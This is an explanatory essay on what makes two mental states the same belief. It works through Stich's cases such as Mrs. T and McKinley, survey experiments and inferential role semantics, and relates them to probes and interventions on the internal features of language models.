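# Whether a belief's identity depends on its inferential role or its content, and what this means for the internal features of language models

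## What has to match for two states to count as the same belief?

In philosophy, a belief is the state of taking something to be true. It doesn't require strong conviction or even attention. Nearly every adult believes that she has a head, but few think about it. People often compare beliefs when they explain what others do, saying for example that two witnesses believe the same thing, or that a patient no longer believes what she used to. Philosophers disagree about what has to match for two states to count as the same belief.

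The disagreement is sharpest over people who still assert a sentence after losing the related beliefs. In *Some Evidence Against Narrow Causal Accounts of Belief* (1983), the philosopher Stephen Stich described Mrs. T, who says whenever anyone asks that President McKinley was assassinated, but can't say whether he is alive or whether assassination kills. Language models, the programs behind AI chatbots, can end up in a similar state. In *Same Answer, Different Future*, Li, Wu and colleagues (2026) altered the internal numbers of some models so that they made the prediction about a coin that a different record of tosses would have led them to make. In two of the smaller models, the new prediction lasted through a passage about a town library but not through sixteen more tosses. These models gave the answer that the other record would have produced, but the answer was less firm than that record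 should have made it.

Does the woman still have her earlier belief? Does a model whose answer changes so easily share a belief with one that reached the same answer from the evidence? Both answers depend on what makes two states the same belief: the inferences they would support, the other beliefs around them, or the things they refer to.

### A belief at all, and this belief in particular

The question of what makes a state a belief, rather than a wish or a supposition, is easily confused with the question of what makes it a particular belief, such as the belief that it is raining. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Belief* (2006), most contemporary philosophers treat belief as a "propositional attitude", an attitude that a person takes to a proposition, which is what a sentence expresses. People can take different attitudes to the same proposition. Ahmed may hope that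 Alpha Centauri hosts intelligent life, while someone else doubts it and a third person believes it.

On the usual view, a state is a belief because of the general role it plays in a person's mental life. According to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, evidence typically produces beliefs, people rely on them in further reasoning, and they lead people to act in ways that would satisfy their desires if the beliefs were true. For example, a woman sees drops on the window and comes to believe that it is raining. She concludes that the match is off, and she picks up an umbrella because she wants to stay dry.

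A thought experiment in Stich's *Beliefs as Mental Sentences*, another chapter of the same 1983 book, shows why this role matters. A tiny screen inside a person's head always displays English sentences listing exactly what she believes. A surgeon then removes the screen, and this changes neither what she does nor what passes through her mind. Stich would not count the sentences on the screen as her beliefs, since they were an accurate by-product with no effect on her thoughts or behavior.

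All beliefs share this general role, so something more specific has to distinguish the belief that it is raining from the belief that it is snowing. Representationalists, who hold that beliefs are items inside the mind, combine the two requirements in one definition. As *AI Wellbeing* (2025) roughly puts it, to believe that P is to have an internal item with the right causal powers and with P as its content.

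Some philosophers, called dispositionalists, hold that believing P means being disposed to act as if P, to assent to P, and to be surprised if P turns out false, rather than having a particular internal state. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy has an example of an alien, Rudolfo, who settles in the United States and becomes a tax lawyer and football fan. Dispositionalists would say he believes that a field goal is worth three points, whatever is in his head. On this view, the question of whether two believers share a belief becomes a question about which dispositions they must have in common.

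### Vehicle, content, token, type

The vehicle of a belief is the physical or computational item that carries it, such as a state of the brain or a pattern of numbers in a computer. Its content is what it represents as being so, usually given by a "that" clause, as in the belief *that McKinley was assassinated*. *Architecture-Dependent Causal Transfer of Activation States Across Large Language Models* (2026) describes an experiment in which a vehicle was transferred without its content. The experimenters moved an internal state from one language model into another. The transplant had an effect, because they could work out which question the state had come from by examining the text the receiving model then wrote. But the text often didn't answer that question, and sometimes wasn't even on its topic. It was loosely related material from the same general field, such as mathematics or animal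 anatomy.

Philosophers also distinguish tokens from types. The phrase "rain follows rain" contains two tokens of the word type "rain". Similarly, when two neighbours both believe that it is raining, each has a separate token state. Asking whether they have the same belief means asking whether those two tokens belong to one type. Sorting tokens into types is called typing.

A vehicle's appearance does not settle which belief it counts as. Stich's Otto also has a screen in his head, and it displays "It's raining" whenever snow falls. The screen also displays "Rain is white", and when Otto voices the belief he says, in German, that it is snowing. He plainly believes that it is snowing. We could still identify his belief by the words on the screen if we used a translation scheme on which his "raining" stands for snow. But other schemes could map the same words to sleet, or to any sentence one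 likes, so without some further constraint any state would count as any belief.

### Three standards

In the chapter *A Content Theory of Belief*, Stich discusses what the further constraint should be and sets out three ways beliefs can resemble one another.

*Causal potential* is how a state would interact with other states, with stimuli and with behaviour if they were present. Someone who has never heard of Socrates will not infer from "All men are mortal" that Socrates was mortal. By this standard, that does not make her belief different from anyone else's, because she would draw the inference if she came to believe that Socrates was a man. Her belief would be different if she had lost the ability to draw the inference. Stich imagines a man called Dave who, after a sudden breakdown, can no longer reason from "if p then q" and "p" to "q", among other losses. Dave still affirms that if it's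 raining he should take his umbrella, but when he comes to believe that it is raining, he draws no conclusion. Stich is strongly inclined to say that Dave no longer believes what he affirms about the umbrella.

*Surrounding beliefs* are the related beliefs that the subject has at the time, which Stich calls the "doxastic neighborhood". Stich's eight-year-old son could assert that E = mc². The state behind his assertion may well have the same causal potential as a physicist's, since it would combine in the right ways with the rest of physics if he believed that too. But he has almost no beliefs about energy or mass for it to combine with. To Stich, the boy's belief seems radically different from the one he will express in the same words after a decade or two of studying science, and the main change by then will be in his other beliefs.

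*Reference* is the relation between a word or concept and the thing it picks out. In Stich's example, Americans call a certain curly, bitter salad leaf "chicory" and a smooth, conical one "endive", and the British do the reverse. John, an American, and Robin, an Englishman, know almost nothing about either vegetable, but each has heard that "chicory" is bitter, and each declines a salad by saying "No thanks, chicory is bitter." Their beliefs are about different plants. Most of the people Stich asked felt strongly inclined to call these different beliefs, but also felt a somewhat weaker inclination to call them the same. Philosophers disagree about what ties a word to its object. It may be a causal chain leading back through earlier speakers to the object, or the way the speaker's community uses the word.

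Each example changes one respect and leaves the other two more or less alone, at least if the boy's "E" and "m" get their reference from the adults he learned them from:

| Pair of beliefs | Same causal potential? | Same surrounding beliefs? | Same reference? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dave's, before and after his breakdown | No | Yes | Yes |
| The boy's and the physicist's | Yes | No | Yes |
| John's and Robin's | Yes | Yes | No |

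Stich himself does not pick a winner. He thinks that the context of a conversation decides which respect counts, and how heavily.

### Why "role or content" is not one choice

These cases make trouble for the common framing of the dispute as a choice between inferential role and content, because "inferential role" can mean two things. *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* (2025) describes conceptual role semantics as the view that a word gets its meaning from the role the associated concept plays in a person's reasoning or in guiding her actions. That could be the role the concept actually plays or the role it would play if she had other beliefs. The boy's concept of energy plays almost no part in his reasoning now, but it might play a physicist's part if he had a physicist's other beliefs. A philosopher who classifies beliefs by their actual role will therefore separate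 the boy from the physicist, while one who classifies them by their potential role will group the two together, and both can say they are going by inferential role.

For some words, the actual and potential inferential roles hardly differ. The standard example for role theories is "and", whose meaning supposedly lies in the rules for inferring "A and B" from "A" and "B", and each of those from "A and B". Anyone who believes "A and B" needs no further premises to infer "A". The two roles do differ for words like "energy" or "assassinated", because almost every interesting inference involving them needs further premises.

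It is also unclear how much of a state's causal network belongs to its inferential role. William Lycan discusses an idea, drawn from Wilfrid Sellars, that a state in Jones's head counts as the belief that broccoli causes erysipelas (a skin infection) if it plays about the same inferential role for Jones as the corresponding state plays for us. Reasoning about what to do presumably belongs to that role. Stich could not tell whether Sellars and Lycan also meant to include the link between seeing broccoli and believing that there is broccoli on the table, so he introduced his own terms to avoid the problem.

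Whether role and content are separate options depends on what fixes content. If conceptual role semantics is right, role fixes content, so choosing one means choosing both. If reference fixes content, John's and Robin's beliefs differ in content but not in role. Jerry Fodor expected that sorting beliefs by their causes and effects would give the same result as sorting them by content, "plus or minus a bit". Stich thinks the results diverge, and lists Lycan, Hartry Field, John Perry and John McDowell as agreeing with him.

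Li and colleagues propose that two states of a language model hold the same belief only if they agree under every way of asking, both now and after the same new evidence. This is a standard of causal potential, which they quantify with coin tosses. An ideal observer who starts with no view about the coin and sees k heads in n tosses gives heads on the next toss a probability of (k + 1)/(n + 2). One head in two tosses and twenty heads in forty both lead to 0.5. If sixteen more tosses then bring twelve heads, the observer who had seen two tosses moves to 14/20, or 0.70, while the one who had seen forty moves to 33/58, about 0.57. The observers first gave the same probability but held it with very different firmness, so by this criterion they did not have the same belief.

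A written-out record of 64 tosses and a summary of its counts provide the same evidence, so an ideal observer would treat them alike. Yet in five of the six language models that the researchers ran locally, states that began from the same estimate diverged by factors of 1.6 to 2.5 after the same sixteen further tosses. Which format produced the firmer belief varied. Li and colleagues argue that the models hold an answer without its evidence and set its firmness by referring back to the text in their context. If that is right, what a state would do depends on what other text is available, and it may be hard even in principle to separate its causal potential from its surroundings.

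### What there is to compare inside a language model

A language model is a large network that takes in text and computes how likely each possible next piece of text is. (Engineers call these pieces "tokens", a use unrelated to the philosophers' distinction between tokens and types.) The network's weights, or parameters, are numbers that training sets and that ordinarily stay fixed while people use the model. Its activations are numbers that it computes afresh for each text. Each layer turns the list of numbers from the layer before into another list, until the last layer produces the prediction.

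*Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on the internal workings of models, notes that a single unit in a network often responds strongly to several apparently unrelated concepts. Researchers therefore look for directions, which are particular combinations of many activations. A feature is a direction that researchers treat as representing something, or a unit they have trained to pick out such a direction. The survey also requires that a feature's activity predict the presence of a concept, and that changing the feature affect the behaviour that goes with the concept. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) uses "feature" for any subspace of a model's internal representations, roughly any direction or group of directions, and leaves open whether it means anything. Calling something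 a feature can therefore imply different things in different papers.

A probe tests only whether a model's activations predict some property. To build one, researchers run the model on texts they have labelled, for instance as true or false statements, record the activations at some layer, and train a small classifier to recover the labels from them. If the classifier succeeds on new texts, the activations contain the information, but the model may not use it. The removable screen in Stich's fantasy would also have passed this test. Emneby, Yocum and Allen (2026), in *Pretty Linear Liars*, explain one way a probe can go wrong. A probe fitted by ordinary least squares gives too much influence to directions in which the activations barely vary and which line up with the property by accident. Regularisation, a penalty on large coefficients in the probe, reduces that influence. In a toy model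 and in the language model Llama-2-7B, some regularisation gave features that behaved more as they should when the researchers manipulated them, but too much made them worse again.

In an intervention, researchers change an internal state, let the rest of the computation run, and see what changes downstream. Joshi and colleagues use the example of refusal, where a model declines a harmful request. If a probe can predict refusal from the activations at some layer, refusal is decodable there, but this doesn't show that the model represents refusal there, since something in an earlier layer might cause both the activations and the refusal. If researchers replace the activations and the model refuses more often, they have found an effect under the conditions they tested, but they haven't shown that this is *the* mechanism of refusal or that the effect will hold for new kinds of prompts. These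 limits matter for anyone who classifies beliefs by causal potential, because causal potential covers everything a state would do in combination with any other states, and an experiment tests only a few cases.

A person believes that Paris is the capital of France even while she sleeps, so this is a standing belief. A judgement she is making now is an occurrent belief. Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, suggests that a neural network's standing beliefs are in its weights and its current judgements are in its activations. He makes the suggestion in passing and offers no experiment for it. He also warns that finding active concepts is not enough to find a belief. Active features for "kill" and "humans" fit "kill humans" and "don't kill humans" equally well, and even a whole proposition might be represented in the model as a goal or a supposition.

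If the correspondence holds, a probe on the activations detects the model's current judgement and gives at best indirect evidence of the standing beliefs around it. Two models could have the same feature active at the same point in a text about McKinley, with the same effect on the next word, even though one model's weights stored a good deal of information about presidents and death and the other's stored almost none. The two states would differ if the surrounding beliefs have to match, but they might still be the same if only causal potential has to match and the less informed model would reason like the other once given the missing facts.

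## Does Mrs. T still believe that McKinley was assassinated?

Mrs. T was a real woman who worked for Stich's family when he was a child. In *Some Evidence Against Narrow Causal Accounts of Belief*, he idealizes her story somewhat by leaving out all her mental problems except memory loss. As a young woman she was keenly interested in politics, and the assassination of President William McKinley in 1901 shocked her deeply. In her sixties she would still recount it and explain how it had affected the politics of the time. In her seventies her memory began to fade, though her reasoning seemed as sharp as ever. She first forgot recent things, such as who had won a Senate race and where she had left her knitting. Later she could not remember how the Senate differs from the House, and later still she forgot what a president does and who George Washington was.

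Stich reconstructs a conversation with Mrs. T from some weeks before her death. When asked what had happened to McKinley, she said that he was assassinated. She didn't know where he was now. When asked whether he was alive or dead, she asked who they were talking about, and then said that she didn't remember. She could not say what an assassination is or whether it kills the victim. She no longer remembered what dying was, and could not say whether she had died herself. When finally asked whether she remembered what had happened to McKinley, she answered, "Oh, yes. He was assassinated."

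Stich asked people whether Mrs. T believed, at that time, that McKinley was assassinated. He reports that just about everyone answered with a clear no, and he agrees. He thinks someone who has no idea what an assassination is and doesn't grasp the difference between life and death can't believe such a thing. He doesn't say how many people he asked.

### Missing premises and broken links

Stich stipulates that Mrs. T's disease only erased her memories and did not damage her ability to reason about McKinley. If her beliefs were sentences on a tiny screen in her head, the illness would have blanked out one area of the screen after another, until hardly anything remained but "McKinley was assassinated". That sentence would have kept all of its causal potential. If someone restored the rest of the screen to what it held in her prime, the sentence would combine with the others as before, and she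 would again conclude that McKinley was dead.

Without this stipulation the case loses its target, which is any theory that types beliefs by causal potential. On such a theory her state at the end of her life is the same belief that she had in 1901, because it would still do all the same things in the same company. Most people say that she no longer has that belief. If they are right, two states can match in everything they would do and still be different beliefs. A theory that types beliefs by the inferences they actually support escapes the objection, since by the end hers supported almost none. (Jerry Fodor accepted neither kind of theory, and he denied that the case shows beliefs to depend on the whole network around them.)

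Mrs. T could still combine premises but had almost none left. Stich's Dave, who could no longer work out that he should take his umbrella, has the opposite trouble. He is the eighth in a series of nine imaginary men. None of them has forgotten anything, but each reasons worse than the one before. The first has lost only the ability to chain conditionals together. He believes that if his wife works late she won't feed the dog, and that if she doesn't feed the dog he must, but he never concludes that he must feed the dog if she works late. The second also has trouble with "either ... or". He believes that the car keys are on his desk or in the kitchen, finds that they aren't on the desk, and draws no conclusion about the kitchen.

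Missing premises and broken links can look the same in conversation. A woman who has forgotten that assassination kills can't say whether McKinley is dead, and neither can a woman who remembers this but can't connect it to his assassination. One can tell the faults apart by supplying the missing premises. For example, someone might tell Mrs. T that every assassinated person is dead, without mentioning McKinley, and then ask about him again. If she was only missing premises, she will now say that he is dead. If the link is broken, she will accept the new sentence but still not know whether he is dead. Her questioner did half of this test by asking whether an assassinated person dies, and she replied that she used to know all that. If she had said yes and still been unable to say whether McKinley was dead, the fault would have been in the link.

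The result would not show whether she had the belief before the reminder. Someone who types beliefs by causal potential will say that she had it all along but lacked other beliefs to combine it with. Someone who thinks that surrounding beliefs matter will say that she has begun to get it back. Mrs. T could also pass the test without knowing what death is, because "McKinley is dead" follows from "McKinley was assassinated" and "Every assassinated person is dead" by the form of the sentences alone. She would then have three sentences she couldn't explain instead of one. A real patient may well have both faults, since, as Stich notes, real breakdowns are never quite so neatly restricted to one capacity.

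### Too coarse and too fine

Stich's case of Paul suggests that the "no" about Mrs. T doesn't depend on her illness. Scientists in the distant future have a rich new theory, and they express part of it by saying "Hydrogen atoms are single-petaled superheterodyning negentropy flowers." Through some strange accident, that one sentence gets into the head of Paul, who is alive today. If Paul had the rest of the theory, the sentence would play the same role in his thinking as it does in theirs. Sometimes he says it aloud. Stich thinks that common sense hardly counts this as a belief, let alone the scientists' belief, although Paul has lost nothing and reasons perfectly well.

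Stich gives a more everyday example of the same kind, his young son's affirmation that E = mc². He supposes that most literate Americans over the age of seven would affirm the equation, and that for most of them it has few connections to their other beliefs. In this case he says only that he is strongly inclined to say that they and the physicist believe different things.

The pull is weaker again when both believers know a lot. We say that the airship *Hindenburg* exploded because it was filled with hydrogen, and so do the future scientists, but many of their other beliefs about hydrogen are radically different from ours. Stich finds that people who haven't studied philosophy tend to say both that the scientists share our belief about the airship and that they don't. On a causal-potential theory they should share it, assuming that the two states would behave alike if surrounded by the same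 other mental states. Both sides have many related beliefs, so people's judgement depends on whether the surrounding beliefs match as well as on how many there are.

Matching surrounding beliefs are not enough to make two beliefs the same either. In a story by Stich, Tom, a young man of our own time, has picked up a few facts about Dwight Eisenhower, whom he knows only as "Ike". Ike was a soldier and a politician, played a lot of golf, and often muddled his words. Dick, a young man in Victorian England, has picked up the same facts about a public figure of his day, Reginald Angell-James, whom he also knows only as "Ike". When asked about Ike, each says he was some kind of politician who played golf a lot. Stich designed the story so that the two men's states match in causal potential and in surrounding beliefs. Yet most of the people he asked were at first inclined to say that the beliefs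 differ, because they are about different men. The inclination grew stronger when he added that Angell-James never really played golf, which makes Dick's belief false and Tom's true. One informant, a well-known psychologist, had the opposite intuition. The case counts against treating either causal potential or surrounding beliefs as the whole standard.

The chicory case has the same structure. Stich's American informants readily said that John believes chicory is bitter, but hesitated over Robin, an Englishman who uses "chicory" for what Americans call endive. When Stich asked how they would report Robin's belief in Chinese, nearly all said they would use the Chinese word for endive. After that, they were much more willing to say in English that Robin believes endive is bitter. Apparently Robin's use of the word "chicory" had made them hesitate.

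These cases suggest that causal potential is too coarse a standard, because it groups together beliefs that people tell apart. It can also be too fine. Suppose a blind woman and a sighted woman are both told that there is a cat in the next room, and both believe it. Most of us would say that they now believe the same thing. But the sighted woman could have reached her belief by looking through the door, and the blind woman could not, so the possible causal routes to the two beliefs differ greatly. A strict causal-potential theory therefore has to count them as different beliefs. A well-known card puzzle devised by the psychologists Peter Wason and Philip Johnson-Laird raises a similar problem. People who seem to understand the instructions in the same way infer different answers, and many vigorously defend the wrong one. Intuitively, they started from the same beliefs about the task.

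People's judgements shift even here. If the report is about an auburn cat with light blue eyes and a dark brown tail, Stich finds it much less clear that a woman blind from birth comes to believe what the sighted woman believes.

### A matter of resemblance

In *A Content Theory of Belief*, Stich tries to explain all these judgements together by describing what people do when they say what someone believes. Suppose Ann says, "Bob believes that lead floats on mercury." According to Stich, she is attributing a belief to Bob and also giving a small performance. She utters "lead floats on mercury" much as a storyteller says "the sergeant went like *that*" and sweeps a hand through the air. She is claiming that Bob is in a state similar to the one that would normally cause her to say those words if she said them sincerely.

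Stich once looked for a set of conditions that any two beliefs must meet to have the same content, but came to think that there isn't one. He appeals instead to similarity, which comes in degrees and depends on the conversation. For example, the Soviet Union was more like Canada than like Cuba in a discussion of climate and terrain, but more like Cuba in a discussion of political systems. When we compare beliefs, context also determines how much weight we give to similarity in causal pattern, surrounding beliefs or reference. Stich treats causal pattern as the most basic of these, because we look for at least a passing resemblance there before we consider the others, though he allows that other features sometimes matter.

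Early in her illness, when Mrs. T was mislaying her knitting but could still explain the assassination, her state resembled a healthy person's in all three ways. By the time of the conversation, almost all the surrounding beliefs had gone, though Stich stipulates that the state's causal pattern had not changed. He doesn't discuss its reference. If a causal chain ties the name "McKinley" to the man, her use of the name still traced back to what she heard about him as a young woman, and if her community's usage fixes the reference, that had not changed either. Her ability to refer to him would have weakened only on the older view that a speaker's own beliefs settle whom a name refers to, because the one thing she still believed about him, that he was assassinated, is also true of Lincoln.

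So she declined gradually, and mainly on one dimension. Stich asks when her belief stopped having the same content as his, and finds no comfortable answer. Her belief became less and less the belief that McKinley was assassinated. When philosophers ask him what the content of her belief was by the end, he replies that the question makes no sense until someone defines "content". In his view, people describe a belief with a sentence of their own, which fits more or less well, rather than finding a content inside the belief.

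If this is right, a change of situation should be able to change the verdict on Mrs. T's belief even though nothing changes in her head. Stich gives an example. At about the time of the conversation, experimenters show her a man she cares for, wired to a chair and screaming as if in pain from electric shocks. They tell her that she can stop the shocks by pressing the red button if McKinley was assassinated or the green one if he was not. She rushes to the red button. Stich finds it almost impossible to avoid saying that she does so because she believes McKinley was assassinated. The buttons shift attention from everything she could no longer explain in the interview to an inference she can still make.

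In the button story, the experimenters in effect supply a premise. They give Mrs. T a conditional about McKinley, and she combines it with what she still remembers. The same instructions wouldn't help Dave, because he couldn't combine the two. But Mrs. T could choose correctly just by matching the words she hears to the sentence she remembers. The story makes it natural to say she believes that McKinley was assassinated, but it doesn't show that she understands this any better than she did in the interview.

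Context has the same effect on perceptual beliefs. Peter is colour-blind and doesn't know it. While packing away Christmas decorations by colour, he examines a bright green ball and puts it in the red box. A colleague tells him that he can't really believe the ball is red, and we are inclined to agree. Peter later works nights at a chemical factory, with orders to pull the red lever if the alarm sounds. One night it sounds, but a pile of papers hides the red lever, so he pulls a large green one, with disastrous results. Because this story is about his reasons for acting rather than his eyesight, it now seems entirely natural to say that he pulled the lever because he believed it was red.

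Stich argues that believing something can be a matter of degree even if it doesn't sound like one. Being a couch or a cup doesn't sound like a matter of degree either, but we can imagine a row of objects that starts with a clear couch and becomes less and less couch-like. A claim of similarity can also be strict, which addresses the worry that resemblance is too loose a notion to explain why a small change in the words of a belief report can make a true report false. Two portraits in a gallery may be similar even if only one sitter wears earrings, but an expert comparing a Rembrandt with a forgery would never call them similar if the forger had left the earrings out.

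A more serious difficulty is that a defender of the account can explain almost any verdict after the fact by supposing that the context gave more weight to one dimension or another. Stich offers no detailed proposal about how context sets the weights, and leaves that to people who build computer models of the mind. The account can still be tested. People should become less willing to ascribe a belief as the resemblance declines in a fixed context, and their answers about the same believer should change when the emphasis changes. Stich took this dependence on context as a reason to doubt that a science of the mind could use the notion of belief.

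### What other people say about such cases

Stich relied on what he and his acquaintances found natural to say, and he warned that such judgements vary with the framing of the question. Hewson (1994), in *Empirical Evidence Regarding the Folk Psychological Concept of Belief*, tested one of Stich's stories on 150 participants, 15 of them psychology undergraduates and the rest people who answered a call by email. Each participant read one version of the Ike story and one version of a story about identical twins, and said for each story whether the two believers had the same belief.

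One version of the Ike story was Stich's own, and the other stressed how alike the two Ikes were. In the twin story, a woman called Sara sees Jim walk past, mistakes him for his twin brother Sam, and thinks "there goes Sam". Elsewhere, Jane sees the real Sam and thinks the same words. In one version, both women know Sam and normally call him by his name. In the other, Jane has never heard of Sam and has always known Jim as "Sam". Half of the questionnaires simply asked whether the beliefs were the same. The other half asked participants to imagine being scientists who wanted to predict behaviour.

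| Story | Question | Same | Different | Unclear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ike, Stich's version | Plain | 40% | 37% | 23% |
| Ike, Stich's version | Predict behaviour | 39% | 26% | 35% |
| Ike, likenesses stressed | Plain | 41% | 22% | 37% |
| Ike, likenesses stressed | Predict behaviour | 60% | 10% | 30% |
| Twins, both women know Sam | Plain | 69% | 14% | 17% |
| Twins, both women know Sam | Predict behaviour | 67% | 11% | 22% |
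| Twins, "Sam" names different men | Plain | 44% | 40% | 16% |
| Twins, "Sam" names different men | Predict behaviour | 34% | 32% | 34% |

Hewson concluded that the everyday concept of belief is "narrow", meaning that it depends on what is in the believer's head and not on what the belief is about. "Different" was not the most popular answer in any of the eight conditions, and "same" was clearly ahead in three. Stich had reported that most people were initially inclined to call Tom's and Dick's beliefs different, but Hewson's participants divided almost evenly on his story.

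The twin stories give less support to the narrow reading than Hewson supposed. Two of the three clear majorities come from the version in which both women know Sam. Hewson treats Sara's belief as being about Jim because Jim caused it, but it is more natural to call it a false belief about Sam. If so, both women have beliefs about the same man, and people who go by reference should answer "same". When the name actually referred to different men, the share answering "same" to the plain question fell from 69% to 44%, and "different" rose from 14% to 40%. This was the only one of the three changes Hewson tested that had a statistically significant effect, and it looks like evidence that reference has some influence on people's answers.

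When the Ike story stressed likenesses and the question was about predicting behaviour, 60% of readers called the beliefs the same. Stich could accept that result, since both changes direct attention away from reference. But neither change had a significant effect on its own, and with eight questionnaires shared among 150 people, each condition had only about 37 readers.

Hewson didn't test the case of Mrs. T, but some participants' comments bear on it. Participants who called Tom's and Dick's beliefs different often said that a Victorian and a modern American would have different ideas about golf. Many others said they couldn't decide without knowing more about what else the two men believed. Hewson took this as a sign that people treat beliefs somewhat holistically. The comments fit Stich's claim that surrounding beliefs matter, even in a story he wrote to keep those beliefs the same.

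Other experiments might lead one to expect a "yes" about Mrs. T. In *When Words Speak Louder Than Actions* (2014), Rose, Buckwalter and Turri described Don, who recovers from a brain injury but says that his wife is an impostor, a delusion known as Capgras syndrome. Don goes on eating, living and sleeping with her in one version, as many real patients do, and refuses to share meals and a bed with her in another. At least 90% of participants ascribed the belief to him in each version, although many philosophers had argued that such a delusion is not a proper belief, because the patient doesn't act on it.

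In another experiment, how often Don told Katherine that she was an impostor strongly affected whether participants thought he believed it. He said it either once or every day, and always behaved as though she was his wife. Participants rated their agreement that he believed she was an impostor on a scale from −3 to 3. The average was −0.76 when he said it only once and 1.54 when he said it daily.

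In *Behavioral Circumscription and the Folk Psychology of Belief*, Rose, Machery, Stich and colleagues (2017) presented a version of the story to 5,788 people in 22 countries. Among those who understood the story, 91% said that Don believed his wife was an impostor when he acted accordingly, and 80% still said so when he didn't. The percentages were noticeably lower in Iran and in Guangzhou, China. The researchers proposed that people consider sincere assertions first, and look at a person's other behaviour only if there is no assertion.

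Mrs. T meets that standard as well as Don does. She is sincere, and she gives the same answer about McKinley whenever anyone asks. But the proposed rule is about assertions that conflict with a person's actions, and the evidence against Mrs. T is that she also says, repeatedly and just as sincerely, that she doesn't know what assassination is. Don has regained his intelligence and nearly all his mental skills, and nothing suggests that he doesn't know what an impostor is. So these experiments don't contradict Stich's informants. They suggest that people will overlook a good deal of odd behaviour in a believer who understands his own words. A direct test would hold Mrs. T's answer about McKinley fixed and vary how many of the follow-up questions she could answer.

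The wording of the question might matter too. Buckwalter, Rose and Turri (2015), in *Belief through Thick and Thin*, told participants about Karen, a student whose parents taught her that the earth is at the centre of the universe. She still rejects the claim that the earth goes round the sun, but she marks it as true in her physics exam. Only 11% said that she believed the claim. When the question was whether she thought so "at least on some level", 66% said yes. If Karen later told her friends that she couldn't deny the evidence, 61% said yes to the original question.

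Buckwalter and colleagues explain this by distinguishing two kinds of belief. A thin belief is information that a person stores and takes to be true. A thick belief also involves something more, such as an emotional commitment or a readiness to speak up for the claim. The people who said no about Mrs. T may have been denying her only a thick belief, and might have agreed that on some level she thought McKinley was assassinated. But she readily asserts it, which is one of the things that is supposed to make a belief thick. She doesn't understand what she asserts at all, so it isn't clear that she has stored the information that McKinley was assassinated rather than just the sentence.

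The same paper contains a result that may weaken Stich's quiz show example. Stich used the quiz show to make it seem natural that a little girl called Alice believes E = mc². Two producers want to keep her from winning the grand prize, and one of them rejects a question about Einstein's equation because "she knows that E = mc²". Stich moves easily between *knows* and *believes*, but many other people don't. In one experiment that Buckwalter and colleagues describe, a student called Kate revises a date thoroughly, panics in the exam, and writes down the right year thinking that it is a guess. When asked whether Kate knew the date, 87% of participants said yes, but only 37% of those asked whether she believed it did. The quiz show may therefore be much better evidence of how people use the word "know" when someone can produce a right answer than of whether Alice, or Mrs. T, has the belief.

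## Can the inferences a state supports fix what it means?

Most people say that Mrs. T has lost her belief about McKinley, and one natural explanation is that she can't draw any conclusions from it. Conceptual role semantics, also called inferential role semantics, builds a theory of meaning on this idea. Gilbert Harman, Hartry Field, Ned Block and Robert Brandom developed the main modern versions, drawing on earlier work by Ludwig Wittgenstein and Wilfrid Sellars.

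### From "and" to "rain"

The theory works best for logical words such as "and", which has an introduction rule for inferring "A and B" and an elimination rule for drawing inferences from it. According to *Inferentialism, Australian-Style*, a mental symbol stands for conjunction if its owner reasons with it by these rules. If a woman writes "blip" where others write "and", but reasons with it by the same rules, she means *and*. If she infers "A blip B" from A alone, and can't infer A from "A blip B", she means something closer to *or*.

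Ned Block (1986), in *Advertisement for a Semantics for Psychology*, gives a similar account of "if ... then". Suppose a man has an inner sentence in which some symbol links "Felix is a cat" to "Felix is an animal". The symbol means "if ... then" when the sentence affects his thinking in these ways. When he accepts that Felix is a cat, he tends to accept that Felix is an animal. When he learns that Felix isn't an animal, he tends to deny that Felix is a cat. When he wonders whether Felix is an animal, he tends to check whether Felix is a cat. Stich's Dave doesn't meet the first condition, because he drew no conclusion about his umbrella when he saw that it was raining.

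Of a thought's effects, only those that matter for reasoning and decisions belong to its conceptual role. The role excludes any effect that a happy thought has on someone's health, for example. Block compares this to the culinary role of herring, which covers what people do with them at dinner but not the amusement they may give to penguins.

Words like "rain" have no short list of inference rules. *Elenchus* (2026), which describes a way of building knowledge bases from dialogues, explains a sentence's inferential role as what it follows from, what follows from it, and what it is incompatible with. From "it's raining" a person may infer that there are clouds and that the streets are wet. These inferences aren't valid by their form alone, unlike those that use "and". Brandom, following Sellars, calls them material inferences and treats them as basic. On his view, people use "if it's raining,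 the streets are wet" to state an inference they were already making.

Scientific terms give the theory some of its best support. Block (1997) points out in *Semantics, Conceptual Role* that students learn "force", "mass" and "momentum" together, by learning to solve problems with them, rather than one at a time from definitions in words they already understand. Block counts both what a thought actually does and what it would do in other circumstances as part of its role.

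Brandom takes inferential roles to consist of commitments, rather than causes and effects as Block does. According to *Asymmetric Communication* (2026), Brandom holds that to assert something is to undertake a commitment, and to understand an assertion is to track what follows from it and whether the speaker was entitled to make it. On this view, a speaker can have commitments she doesn't notice, so Mrs. T's listeners could perhaps hold her to the conclusion that McKinley is dead, even if she would never reach it herself.

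### Field's test

In 1977 Field proposed an exact test for sameness of role. He described a thinker's reasoning by her degrees of belief, which are numbers from 0 to 1. P(A | C) stands for her degree of belief in A on the supposition that C is true. Two sentences A and B have the same conceptual role for her if and only if

P(A | C) = P(B | C) for every sentence C.

Suppose a student has heard of Cicero and Tully but doesn't know that they are the same Roman. Her beliefs leave open twenty possibilities, which she considers equally likely. Cicero was a lawyer in ten of them, Tully was a lawyer in ten, and both were lawyers in only five. The table shows how confident she is in each sentence under different suppositions.

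| Supposition C | Possibilities in which C is true | "Cicero was a lawyer" | "Tully was a lawyer" |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20 | 10/20 = 0.50 | 10/20 = 0.50 |
| Most famous Romans studied law | 8 | 6/8 = 0.75 | 6/8 = 0.75 |
| Cicero won a famous trial | 10 | 9/10 = 0.90 | 5/10 = 0.50 |

The first two rows don't distinguish the sentences, but the third does, and that is enough to show a difference. If reference alone fixed meaning, the sentences would be equivalent, because both names refer to the same man. It would then be hard to explain why news of the trial makes her more confident of one and not of the other. For a classicist who is certain that Cicero was Tully, the two columns would always match.

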